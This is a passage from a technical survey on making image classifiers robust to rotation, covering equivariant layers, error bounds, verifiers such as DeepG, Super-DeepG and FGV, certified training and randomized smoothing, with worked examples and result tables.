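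The filter reduced the equivariance error in all twelve comparisons and raised accuracy in eleven, usually by one to three points. Rahman and Yeh attribute the much larger drops in accuracy to discarding too many orientations, but D24 does far better with a third of its members than with half.

The difference is whether the remaining rotations include the quarter turn. In C24, a quarter turn moves the responses by six places, which maps the kept orientations onto each other if the network keeps every second or third one, but not every fourth. In D24, it moves them by three places, so the kept orientations map onto each other only if the network keeps every third one. All three networks that lose the quarter turn score below 60% on the digits, while the others score at least 79%. Preserving the exact symmetry of the pixel grid appears to matter more than the number of orientations.

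Even with 24 orientations, the C24 network's accuracy fell from 69.3% on upright CIFAR-10 pictures to 37.1% over the orbit. Its equivariance error was 0.32 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.06 on the digits. Rahman and Yeh acknowledge that their experiments use only small networks and datasets.

### Features that cancel the angle

*On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (Karella, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that does not use a list of orientations. SE(2) is the group of all rotations and shifts of the plane. At each position, the layer measures the surrounding patch with filters that repeat k times around the circle, much like steerable filters. Each measurement m_k is a complex number, and rotating the patch by θ adds kθ to the phase of m_k without changing its magnitude.

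The layer keeps the magnitudes and combines the phases φ_k so that the angle cancels:

cos(φ_k − k · φ₁).

Suppose φ₁ is 20° and φ₂ is 100°, so φ₂ − 2φ₁ is 60°. After a 30° turn, the phases are 50° and 160°, and the difference is still 60°. A phase is unreliable when its magnitude is close to zero, so the layer also multiplies the cosine by a factor that becomes small in such cases.

With real-valued filter profiles, the formula as printed makes the features invariant to reflection as well, because mirroring a patch reverses the sign of the phase difference and a cosine is the same for 60° and −60°. This is harmless for tissue, but it conflicts with the claim that the features preserve everything except rotation and shift.

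Karella and colleagues compared their network with one from Weiler and Cesa's family of networks. They measured consistency by the distance between the lists of scores a network gives an upright image and its rotated version.

| Dataset | Accuracy, new | Accuracy, older | Score change, new | Score change, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated test set | 99.42% | 97.20% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Rotated MNIST | 99.08% | 98.82% | 0.01 | 0.64 |
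| Aerial scenes | 85.77% | 84.02% | 1.66 | 5.13 |
| Satellite images | 95.29% | 93.90% | 0.71 | 1.60 |
| Textures (top five labels) | 67.14% | 67.18% | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| Electron microscopy | 87.02% | 87.32% | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| Galaxies | 83.30% | 84.39% | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Colorectal tissue | 92.30% | 91.58% | 0.59 | 1.16 |

The new network's scores changed less than the older design's on every dataset, and it had 28% to 67% fewer parameters. It was more accurate on five of the eight datasets. However, the older design's 98.82% accuracy on rotated MNIST is below the 99.32% implied by the error rate that Gruver and colleagues quote, so the comparison doesn't show that design at its best.

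The score changes also depend on the scale of the scores, which can differ between networks. By the margin rule above, a change of 1.66 is guaranteed to leave the label the same only if the margin exceeds 2.35. The table gives summary figures, so the change for a particular aerial photograph could be larger. Karella and colleagues describe the invariance as approximate on a pixel grid.

### Bounds that shrink with the pixels

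A proven limit on the equivariance error would be stronger than a measurement. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, derive one for networks that output pictures. If h is the width of a pixel, then

error ≤ C · h² + C′ · ‖w − ŵ‖.

The second term applies to networks that learn a distorted version of rotation, where w is the learned distortion and ŵ is the correct one. For ordinary rotations, this term is zero and halving the pixel width divides the bound by four, as long as C stays the same.

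The proof applies to images sampled from a smooth scene with limited slope and curvature. It assumes the scene is rotated before sampling, as when a camera turns, so it doesn't cover stored images that software rotates by interpolation. It covers only the rotations in the network's own finite group, so a bound for eight orientations applies at 45° but not at 44°.

The size of C raises a further problem, which the following calculation, not part of the paper, makes visible. For the first layer, C includes the term 8 · F · H · p², where F limits the picture's brightness, H limits the filter's curvature and p is the filter's width in pixels. The proof requires the filter to fall smoothly to zero within (p + 1)/2 pixels of its centre. If its peak is P, its curvature must reach at least 8P / ((p + 1)² · h²). This cancels the h² in the bound, which is therefore at least

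64 / (p + 1)² · (F · P · p²).

The last bracket is the largest output the filter could produce. Two outputs can differ by at most twice this output, but for a 3 × 3 filter the bound is at least four times it, so the bound is true but gives no information, however small the pixels are. The bound shrinks only if the filters cover the same part of the scene with more and more pixels. In the bound for a whole network, such terms add up over the layers, and a ten-layer network would need filters at least 41 pixels wide before the bound could exclude anything.

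## Proving a label for every angle in a range

Deterministic methods certify a stored picture for a whole range of angles in two stages. First, they bound the brightness each pixel can have at any angle in the range. These bounds define a set of pictures that includes every rotated version, along with many that no rotation produces. Then they carry the bounds through the network, layer by layer, to get bounds on the class scores. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the network labels the whole set correctly, including every rotated version.

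The verifier checks a set that contains every rotated image in the range, plus extra images that no rotation produces. These extra images can make a proof fail even when the label holds for every angle, but a proof that succeeds is still valid. Most progress since 2019 has come from making the set smaller, computing it faster, or training networks whose label stays the same across a larger set.

### Why an interval for each pixel is too loose

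The simplest bounds give each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness. Here are two pixels with made-up values at three angles:

```
angle      0°      3°      6°
p          0.20    0.35    0.38
q          0.30    0.39    0.48
```

Suppose a very simple network answers "ship" whenever q is brighter than p. At all three angles, q is brighter by at least 0.04. To cover every angle from 0° to 6°, the interval for p must include 0.20 to 0.38, and the interval for q must include 0.30 to 0.48. The worst case within these intervals is q at 0.30 and p at 0.38, which makes q darker by 0.08, so the proof fails. That case combines q from the picture at 0° with p from the picture at 6°. No single rotated picture contains both values, but the intervals allow them together because they don't record that the two pixels share an angle.

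Verifiers that compute the intervals one operation at a time lose even more precision. Rotating the nine-pixel image by an angle between 0° and 1° gives the middle pixel on the right a share of 0.982 to 1 from f, a share of 0 to 0.017 from i, and tiny shares from e and h. If the whole image is white, the pixel's new value is exactly 1, because the four shares always add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the shares as unrelated, so it returns a range of 0.982 to 1.018.

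Balunović and colleagues compared interval bounds with DeepG's bounds on handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way. Of the 98 digits that their network classified correctly, interval bounds proved the label for 7 and DeepG's bounds for 86. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, intervals certified no images and DeepG certified 77%. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) argues that the bounds from Semantify-NN, a system that adds the rotation to the network as extra layers, are also often too loose to be informative.

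### Fitting lines to sampled angles

DeepG treats everything between the angle and a pixel's final brightness as a single function g(θ), and encloses that function between two straight lines. For the lower line Aθ + B, the residual is the gap

r(θ) = g(θ) − Aθ − B.

DeepG evaluates g at randomly chosen angles and finds the line that stays below every sampled value with the smallest average gap to those values. Finding this line is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

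For pixel p, with samples at 0°, 3° and 6°, the best lower line is 0.20 + 0.03θ. The average residual depends only on the line's height at the mean sampled angle, 3°. The line can't rise above the samples at 0° and 6°, so its height at 3° is at most 0.29, and the residuals are 0, 0.06 and 0. The best upper line has to pass through the middle sample, and any slope from 0.01 to 0.05 gives the same average gap. With a slope of 0.03, the upper line is 0.26 + 0.03θ.

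Fitting the whole function at once matters as much as using lines instead of intervals. Balunović and colleagues also built a version that bounded each addition and multiplication with its own lines. For rescaling of up to 4%, intervals certified none of the images, that version certified 23%, and DeepG certified 75%.

### Shifting the lines until they hold everywhere

At this point the lines are correct only at the sampled angles. To cover the angles in between, DeepG needs a limit L on how steeply the residual can rise or fall. If an interval of angles has width w and midpoint m, then every angle in it satisfies

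r(θ) ≥ r(m) − L · w/2,

since no angle is further than w/2 from the midpoint.

Suppose the slope of p's residual is never more than 0.05 per degree in either direction. Dividing the 6° into 60 subintervals makes each one 0.1° wide, so the residual can drop by at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 below its value at the nearest midpoint. If the smallest of the 60 midpoint residuals is 0, the residual is never below −0.0025 anywhere. Lowering the line by 0.0025 therefore makes it a valid bound at every angle from 0° to 6°:

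g(θ) ≥ 0.1975 + 0.03θ.

If one of the midpoints had revealed a residual of −0.01, the shift would be 0.0125.

With only one subinterval, the midpoint is 3°, where the residual is 0.06, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.06 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.09. The line would have to drop by 0.09, 36 times as far as with more subintervals.

Raising the upper line by 0.0025 in the same way gives 0.2625 + 0.03θ. The two lines are 0.065 apart at every angle, while the interval was at least 0.18 wide. They also solve the problem with the two pixels. If q is exactly 0.30 + 0.03θ, then

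q − p ≥ (0.30 + 0.03θ) − (0.2625 + 0.03θ) = 0.0375,

so q is brighter than p at every angle in the range.

DeepG repeatedly splits the subinterval with the worst bound, rather than using equal subintervals, and stops when the result is within a chosen tolerance of the true minimum. In the earlier rotated-digit example, the fitted line was 1.07 − 0.90θ, with θ in radians, and the corrected line was 0.97 − 0.90θ. The shift of 0.10 is the violation of 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02.

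The slope limit must also be proven, since a guess would make the method unsound. DeepG differentiates the formula for the pixel and evaluates the derivative with interval arithmetic over all angles in the subinterval. The brightness curve has a kink, and therefore no derivative, wherever the source point crosses a line between pixels. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that bounding the slope at the angles where it exists is enough. They compute a separate bound for each patch of pixels that the source point may cross and keep the largest.

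Slopes can be much steeper than in the example. A corner pixel of a 28 × 28 digit is about 19 pixels from the centre, so its source point moves a third of a pixel per degree of rotation. The largest slope bound Cohen and colleagues found for their MNIST images was 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree.

### Carrying the bounds through the network

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums, and a weighted sum of lines is also a line. To bound a sum from below, the verifier uses the lower line of every input with a positive weight and the upper line of every input with a negative weight. The calculation for q − p is an example with weights 1 and −1.

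ReLU, the function between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero, is harder. If the bounds show that its input is always positive, the input passes through unchanged, and if it is always negative, the output is zero. If the input may have either sign, the verifier has to enclose a function with a corner between straight lines. For an input x between −1 and 3, the best upper line is

0.75 · (x + 1),

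which meets the true output at both ends. At x = 0, it gives 0.75, but the true output is 0. Later layers multiply and add up these errors.

To prove the label, DeepG uses the verifier DeepPoly, which traces linear bounds back through the earlier layers to the angle. The bounds therefore account for quantities that vary together.

In a large network, this second stage takes most of the time. Balunović and colleagues certified rotations of up to 2° on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-Tiny, which has 312,000 units and a clean accuracy of 83.8%. DeepPoly took an average of 528 seconds per image, while computing the pixel bounds took about 25. The proof succeeded for 91.1% of the correctly classified images with DeepG's bounds and for 1.3% with interval bounds.

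Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's bounds approach the best possible lines as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks. Moderate settings are usually enough. For small rotations combined with rescaling, DeepG certified 96.5% of the images in 1.2 seconds with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it certified 98.2% in 46 seconds. A tolerance of 0.1 was too coarse and reduced the share certified to 54.8%.

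### Two lines on one side

The brightness of p rises quickly up to 3° and then levels off, so a single straight line above it is a poor fit. Batten and colleagues replace each line with several. The lower bound is the highest of a group of lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of another:

max over j of (Aⱼθ + Bⱼ) ≤ g(θ) ≤ min over j of (Cⱼθ + Dⱼ).

With two lines above, p has the upper bound

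min(0.20 + 0.05θ, 0.32 + 0.01θ),

which passes through all three samples. Before any shift, the area between the upper and lower bounds falls from 0.36 to 0.18, exactly half. A second line below p would not help, because the maximum of several lines can only bend upwards and p bends downwards. This restriction keeps the set of allowed values convex, meaning free of dents, which many verifiers require.

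Finding the best set of lines is a hard optimisation problem, mainly because the best places to switch from one line to the next are unknown in advance. Batten and colleagues use two lines and choose the switch point with a rule of thumb. For the upper bound, they first fit a single lower line and a single upper line, then place the switch at the sample furthest above the lower line. For p, that is the sample at 3°. They then fit each of the two lines by solving a small linear program, and shift the result so that it also holds between samples, as in DeepG.

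They combined these bounds with a solver called Venus, which can consider both cases of a ReLU separately instead of enclosing its corner between lines. Given enough time, such a solver finds either a proof or a counterexample for the set it receives. In one experiment, they rotated 50 MNIST digits by up to 10° either way, without dividing the range, and allowed 30 minutes per image. For a small convolutional network, single lines certified 20% of the digits and double lines 48%. Double lines also reduced the average time from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds. For a six-layer fully connected network and rotations of up to 15°, neither method certified more than 2% of the digits. Many of the remaining runs found a counterexample or ran out of time.

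The advantage is smaller when the range is split into pieces. On the 98 digits and 30-degree range used for DeepG, with the range split into ten pieces, Venus certified 89 digits with single lines and 91 with double lines, while DeepG certified 86. The solver and the constraint that brightness stays between 0 and 1 therefore contributed more of the gain than the second line did.

### Why dividing the range helps

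All the verifiers described here can divide a range of angles into pieces and prove the label for each piece separately. If every proof succeeds and the pieces cover the whole range, the label is proven for every angle in it. Each piece has its own pair of lines for every pixel and needs its own pass through the network, unlike the subintervals used to shift the lines, which involve only the pixel's brightness curve.

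A curved function looks straighter over a shorter range. If a smooth curve's second derivative is at most M in size, a straight line between two of its points that are w apart misses it by at most

M · w²/8.

When lines bound a pixel's value, halving the width w of each piece of the angle range divides the error by four. An interval has to cover the pixel's whole rise or fall, so halving w only halves the interval's width. To reduce the error by a factor of 100, lines need about ten times as many pieces and intervals about a hundred times as many. Kinks weaken the advantage of lines, since the error in a piece that contains a kink shrinks only in proportion to w.

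Shorter pieces also help in the second stage. Narrower bounds on the pixels give narrower bounds on the input to each ReLU, so fewer of these inputs can be either positive or negative. Both effects help explain why DeepG certified more digits with 1-degree pieces than with 6-degree ones in the experiment described earlier.

Batten and colleagues argue against relying on many pieces because each one requires another call to the verifier. With a solver that takes minutes per call, 60 pieces can take hours. A fast verifier makes using many pieces more practical, and two other systems take this approach.

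### Fast intervals and certified training

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* returns to plain intervals and computes them fast enough to split the range of angles into a very large number of pieces. The source coordinates and interpolation weights depend on the angles and the image size but not on the pixel values, so its verifier, FGV (Fast Geometric Verifier), computes the intervals for the weights once per piece and reuses them for thousands of images. More than 99% of the weights are typically zero, so FGV stores only the nonzero ones and multiplies them by the pixel values on a graphics processor.

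In the network stage, FGV computes each weighted sum at the centres of the intervals, then adds up the half-widths multiplied by the absolute weights. In the earlier example, p is 0.29 ± 0.09 and q is 0.39 ± 0.09, so q − p is 0.10 ± 0.18. The half-widths add up even though the network subtracts the pixels, which is why the bounds loosen so quickly.

FGV makes up for this by using very small pieces. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10° in either direction, the pieces are 0.0002° wide, so there are 100,000 per image. Even pieces this small aren't enough for most networks. The second half of the method, certified geometric training, therefore trains the network so that interval bounds on its scores stay narrow.

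For a piece of the range, define the worst-case scores as the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. The label is proven for that piece if the correct class still has the highest score in this list. Let ℓ be the usual training loss, which is small when the correct class is well ahead. At each training step, the method picks a random angle θ from the range and minimises

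κ · ℓ(scores of the picture turned by θ) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores from θ − ν to θ + ν).

The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards provable ones. The number κ, which sets the balance between them, falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, while ν grows from zero to its final value.

Suppose there are two classes, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(wrong score − correct score)). The turned picture scores 3 for the correct class and 1 for the wrong one, and the worst-case scores are 1.5 for the correct class and 2 for the wrong one. The two losses are 0.13 and 0.97, so with κ = 0.5 the total is 0.55. The network gives the right label, but most of the loss comes from the failed proof. Training can reduce the loss by changing the weights to narrow the bounds or widen the margin.

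Ideally, the second term would cover every piece of the range, but that could require 100,000 passes through the network for each training picture. Sampling one piece covers the range on average over many steps. On CIFAR-10, one round of training took 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 for ordinary training on rotated copies.

The researchers compared four training methods on CIFAR-10, all tested with FGV on 10,000 images and rotations of up to 10°:

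| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated copies only | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Rotated copies with adversarial noise | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Rotated copies with interval bounds on noise | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| Certified geometric training | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Adversarial noise is a set of small pixel changes, chosen at each step to make the network fail. The third method proves robustness to all such small changes, most of which rotation cannot cause, and loses much more clean accuracy. Certified geometric training uses bounds that match the rotation and performs better on both measures. The 0.04% in the first row means that FGV certified only 4 of the 10,000 images. Some of the others may also keep their labels under rotation, but FGV did not prove it.

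A larger ν usually raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. In the same study's tests on CIFAR-10 images that were both rotated and sheared, going from the smallest ν to a medium one raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to 51.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.5% to 70.1%. Going to the largest ν reduced clean accuracy further, to 66.6%, and slightly reduced certified accuracy.

The method also works for networks that return a number instead of a label. One such network predicts a car's steering angle. After ordinary training, its proven range of outputs under rotations of up to 2° was 180° wide, which covers every possible answer. After certified training, the range was 5.4° wide on average.

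### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, combines DeepG's lines with FGV's use of a graphics processor. It keeps DeepG's three steps but removes their sequential parts, which are the linear program for each pixel and the repeated splitting of subintervals.

Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since raising a line that touches none would reduce every residual. Super-DeepG therefore takes each sample in turn as a pivot and finds the best line through it. To stay below the samples to the pivot's right, the line's slope can be at most the smallest slope from the pivot to any of them. To stay below the samples to the left, it must be at least the largest slope from the pivot to any of those. Within these limits, the largest slope is best if the pivot is left of the mean angle, and the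 smallest is best if it is to the right.

For pixel p, the three pivots give:

| Pivot | Limits on the slope | Best line | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | At most 0.03 | 0.20 + 0.03θ | 0.02 |
| 3° | At least 0.05 and at most 0.01 | None | – |
| 6° | At least 0.03 | 0.20 + 0.03θ | 0.02 |

The result is the line that the linear program found. Every pixel and every pivot needs the same few operations, so a graphics processor can handle all of them at once.

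The printed formula swaps the two cases. For the leftmost sample, it uses the steepest connection to samples further left, but there are none. This is probably a misprint, since the software matches DeepG's results. A poorly chosen line also couldn't lead to a false certificate, because the next step corrects any line that is too high.

For that step, Super-DeepG divides each piece into N equal subintervals and evaluates all the midpoints together. The correction to the lower line is

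δ = (smallest midpoint residual) − L · (width of the piece)/(2N).

This is the calculation shown for p, with N = 60. To keep the second term below a tolerance ε, N must be at least L · (width of the piece)/(2ε). For p, a tolerance of 0.0001 requires 1,500 subintervals. With the steepest slopes in MNIST, a 6-degree piece requires about ten times as many, and Cohen and colleagues use 14,500. The software can tighten the correction further by computing a separate slope limit for each subinterval.

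The bounds then form an extra first layer of the network. CROWN, an existing verifier, propagates them to the output scores using linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's.

Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG and Super-DeepG on the same networks and the first 100 test images of each dataset:

| Dataset and range | Clean accuracy | Width of pieces | Certified by both | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
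|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | 98% | 6° | 86% | 48.38 s | 1.14 s |
| MNIST, up to 30° | 98% | 1° | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 74% | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |

When Super-DeepG sampled 10 angles per piece instead of 1,000, it still certified 65% of the CIFAR-10 images, and its time fell to 1.90 seconds.

On MNIST, Super-DeepG was faster with 60 small pieces than with 10 large ones because smaller pieces allow coarser settings. For the small pieces, going from 1,000 samples and 14,500 subintervals per piece to 10 samples and 250 subintervals cut the time per image from 8.54 seconds to 0.40 seconds, without changing the number of digits certified.

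Only part of the 526-fold speed-up on MNIST comes from the new formulas, because Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on an ordinary processor. Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG also ran more slowly on their machine than in the original paper. The difference may be large for CIFAR-10, where *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* lists DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same 65%, though on faster hardware and possibly with other settings. Super-DeepG, at 7.58 seconds, would be about ten times faster than that, rather than 315 times.

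Because Super-DeepG is faster, it can also certify larger images. Cohen and colleagues tested it on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and report that neither DeepG nor the piecewise linear method scales to this dataset. They used a network from a 2024 verification competition that had not been trained for robustness to geometric changes. The network classified 59 of the first 100 test images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18 of those 59 for rotations of up to 5° either way, taking 3.73 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues do not report an attack, so it is unknown whether a rotation in that range would change the network's label for any of the other 41.

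The approach also works for transformations other than rotation. Super-DeepG handles shifts, shearing and rescaling, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), from the following month, deals with changes of perspective.

### Specially trained and ordinary networks

FGV depends on special training, unlike Super-DeepG. Cohen and colleagues tested both verifiers on networks with and without this training, using the same graphics processor. The brackets give the width of the pieces and the time per image.

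| Dataset and range | Training | Test images | Clean accuracy | Certified by FGV | Certified by Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° | DeepG's | 100 | 98% | 70% (0.0025°, 2.8 s) | 98% (1°, 0.40 s) |
| MNIST, 30° | Certified | 10,000 | 99.2% | 94.2% (0.25°, 0.002 s) | 94.3% (2°, 0.17 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | DeepG's | 100 | 74% | 23% (0.00002°, 44 s) | 65% (1°, 1.9 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | Certified | 10,000 | 80.5% | 63.2% (0.0002°, 1.0 s) | 63.1% (0.0125°, 1.0 s) |
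| TinyImageNet, 5° | Ordinary | 100 | 59% | 10% (0.0002°, 10–11 s) | 18% (0.02°, 3.7 s) |
| TinyImageNet, 5° | Certified | 10,000 | 26.0% | 13.1% (0.001°, 0.8 s) | 13.0% (0.08°, 1.3 s) |

On networks with certified training, the percentages are nearly identical because Cohen and colleagues chose the width of Super-DeepG's pieces so that it would certify as many images as FGV, which let them compare the times. Super-DeepG might certify more with smaller pieces. Intervals are good enough on these networks, and FGV is much faster on MNIST.

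On the other networks, FGV certifies far fewer images. The CIFAR-10 result stays at 23% even with pieces ten times smaller than in the table, which raise the time to 443 seconds per image. This is odd because Super-DeepG proved that 65 of the 100 images keep their label, and in exact arithmetic interval bounds would also succeed on those images once the pieces were small enough. Rounding may be the cause, since the pieces are so narrow that their two ends are barely distinguishable at the computer's numerical precision.

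Balunović and colleagues trained DeepG's networks on rotated copies with adversarial noise, so Cohen and colleagues' description of them as having no geometric training is true only of the loss function. This kind of training greatly increases the share of images DeepG can certify. For MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels, that share was 12.0% with standard training, 46.5% after training on shifted copies, 20.2% after training with adversarial noise, and 77.0% after training with both. For the network trained on shifted copies, a random search found counterexamples for 4.0% of the images, so about half remained undecided. Adding the noise seems to make a network easier to verify as well as more robust, because the surplus pictures that a verifier has to cover resemble noisy images.

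In 2022, FGV's developers concluded that training a network for provability and checking it with a fast, loose verifier works better than using precise bounds on a network without such training. On MNIST, they compared their 94.2% with DeepG's 86%. But the DeepG figure came from splitting the range into 6-degree pieces, and the same network reaches 98% with 1-degree pieces. That 98% is based on only 100 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 99%, and neither approach is clearly ahead.

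On CIFAR-10, each approach certifies 65 of the same 100 images. Certified training gives higher clean accuracy on the full test set, 80.5% compared with 71.2% for DeepG's network.

On TinyImageNet, the ordinary network's clean accuracy is more than twice the other network's. Its certified accuracy is also higher, at 18% compared with 13%, but with only 100 test images the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. A larger network with certified training had a clean accuracy of 32.2% and a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the same task. However a network was trained, these proofs don't slow its predictions, whereas randomized smoothing has to run the network many times for each one.

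## Statistical certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box instead of carrying bounds through its layers. It takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many randomly perturbed copies of the image, then uses the margin of the vote to prove how far the image can be rotated without changing the result. This works for networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's individual predictions, and it holds only with a stated confidence.

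Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the central theorem in 2019 for random noise added to the pixels. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev extend it to transformations such as rotation.

### A vote over random angles

Let f be an ordinary classifier and R_β x the picture x turned by an angle β. The smoothed classifier g draws β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and returns the label that f gives most often:

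g(x) = the label c for which P(f(R_β x) = c) is largest.

Suppose the leading label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has at most p_B. Suppose also that rotations compose, meaning that a turn by γ followed by a turn by β equals one turn by β + γ. Then g gives x the same label after any turn of up to

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in either direction. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

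With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, the radius r is 15° · 2.56, or about 38°. A closer vote of 0.60 to 0.40 reduces r to 7.6°.

The proof is based on the arrangement of labels that would overturn the vote at the smallest rotation. Turning the picture by γ moves the centre of the bell curve of random angles from 0 to γ, but doesn't change which label f gives at each total angle. The leading label's share falls fastest if f gives that label at every angle up to some threshold and at none beyond it. For an initial share of 0.90, that threshold is 38.4°. The share is still Φ(18.4/30), or 73%, after a turn of 20°, and falls to 50% at 38.4°. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, shows that no other arrangement with the same initial share gives a lower share after the turn.

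A second form of the theorem allows some votes to be wrong for reasons unrelated to the angle. If each vote may fail with probability ρ, the radius becomes

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ)).

With ρ = 0.05, the shares in the example become 0.85 and 0.15, and the radius falls from 38° to about 31°.

### Two turns do not make one

Interpolated rotations don't compose, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Suppose the nine-pixel image again has f white, the other pixels black, and zeros outside the frame. A single 30° rotation leaves the middle pixel on the right with a brightness of 0.43. A 15° rotation leaves it at 0.72, and a second one reduces it by the same factor to 0.51. Rotating the image by 30° and then back leaves the pixel at 0.37, down from 1.

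If an image has already been rotated by γ, smoothing rotates it again by a random angle β, so the classifier's votes are counted on images that have been interpolated twice. The proof uses votes on images rotated once, by β + γ, and therefore interpolated only once. The classifier may label the two kinds of image differently, in which case the calculated radius is no longer guaranteed.

Fischer and colleagues tested how much this matters. They calculated the radius for 30 images per dataset as if rotations composed, then rotated each image by further random angles within its radius. The label changed for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image and no digits. The CIFAR-10 failures fell to ten when they blacked out everything outside a central circle and retrained the network on such images. When they replaced each pair of rotations with a single rotation by the summed angle, all the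 failures disappeared, which suggests that interpolation caused them.

The vote can still be useful without a proof. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by the worst of 100 random angles within 30°, an ordinary network classified 26% correctly and the vote 85%. However, the worst angles seem to have been chosen against the ordinary network, so the 85% may overstate the vote's robustness.

### Absorbing the interpolation error with pixel noise

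To restore the proof, Fischer and colleagues bound the difference between the two kinds of picture,

ε = R_β(R_γ x) − R_{β+γ} x.

The distance between a twice-rotated picture and the corresponding once-rotated picture is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. If this distance is at most E, and no vote changes when a picture changes by a distance of E or less, then each voter gives both pictures the same label, so the theorem holds again.

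Ordinary classifiers don't have such stable votes, so each vote is itself decided by a majority. The software rotates the picture by a random angle, classifies many copies of the result with random noise added to the pixels, and takes the majority label. The original theorem for pixel noise then gives a radius, using the same formula with a distance between pictures in place of an angle. The vote is stable enough if that radius is at least E.

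This condition is hard to meet for large pictures. For ImageNet, the researchers used values of E such as 1.20, with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The radius reaches 1.20 only if at least 99.2% of the noisy copies get the same label. To keep E low, they also blur the pictures slightly and blacken everything outside a central circle.

The bound on E is partly statistical. For each random angle β, interval arithmetic covers every angle γ that an attacker may choose. Fischer and colleagues can test only a sample of β values, so they show with high confidence that the bound holds for all but a small share of possible β values. That share, 0.001 in their main experiments, is included in the formula as part of the failure allowance ρ.

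The outer vote is also a sample. The software counts labels at n random angles and calculates a lower confidence limit for the leading label's true share. With the settings for digits, where n is 200, even a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of only 97.3%. This caps the radius at 57.2°, and at least half of the certified digits reach that cap.

For photographs, the researchers mostly used 50 angles. With 50 angles, the same calculation gives at most 37.5°, and a certificate for 30° is possible with one dissenting vote but not two. Using 200 angles instead of 50 raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for 30° from 19% to 25%, and increased the time per image from 90 to 351 seconds.

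### The original picture and the picture received

Most certificates start from a stored image and cover its rotated versions. A deployed system may instead receive an image that has already been rotated, without access to the original. For pixel noise this doesn't matter, because a certificate of radius r around the received image also covers the original if the two are within r of each other. But rotating an image back doesn't recover the original, so a certificate for rotations of the received image doesn't automatically cover the original.

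Fischer and colleagues offer several guarantees, which differ in how they obtain E. One uses a single E for the whole data distribution. They choose it from training images and estimate q_E, the share of all images for which it holds. The certificate then applies to a received image with probability q_E. In a test on 100 digits that an attack had rotated by up to 30°, they certified for 91 that the label was correct and matched the original's.

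Calculating E separately for each test image gives smaller values and more certificates, but requires the original, unrotated image. The result predicts how often the classifier will withstand rotation on new images, but does not certify a new image that arrives already rotated. The table compares the two ways of calculating E at 30°, with 200 random angles for digits and 50 for the other images.

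| Dataset | One E for the distribution | Certified | Separate E per image (average) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 85% | 0.34 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 19% | 0.34 | 22% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 6% | 0.86 | 11% |

The strictest version uses only the received picture. For each pixel, it calculates an interval that contains that pixel's value in every original that could have produced the picture. For example, suppose a received pixel has brightness 0.9 and is a weighted average of an original pixel p, with weight 0.8, and p's unknown neighbours, with total weight 0.2. The neighbours contribute between 0 and 0.2, so p must be at least 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Several received pixels depend on p, so the software can intersect the intervals they give, then repeat the calculation with the narrower intervals.

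On digits rotated by up to 10°, the vote was correct for 82% of the attacked pictures, and the method certified an unchanged label for 81%. The method fails on ImageNet photographs because the intervals are so wide that E is about 40, while a usable value would be 2 or less.

### From 73% to 50% on Restricted ImageNet

The introduction to the 2020 conference version claims a provable accuracy of 73% for rotations of up to 30° on Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The later version gives 50%. A footnote in the later version attributes the changed results to a programming error, since corrected, and the acknowledgements thank two researchers who worked on *TSS*, the other main smoothing method for rotation, for pointing out the error.

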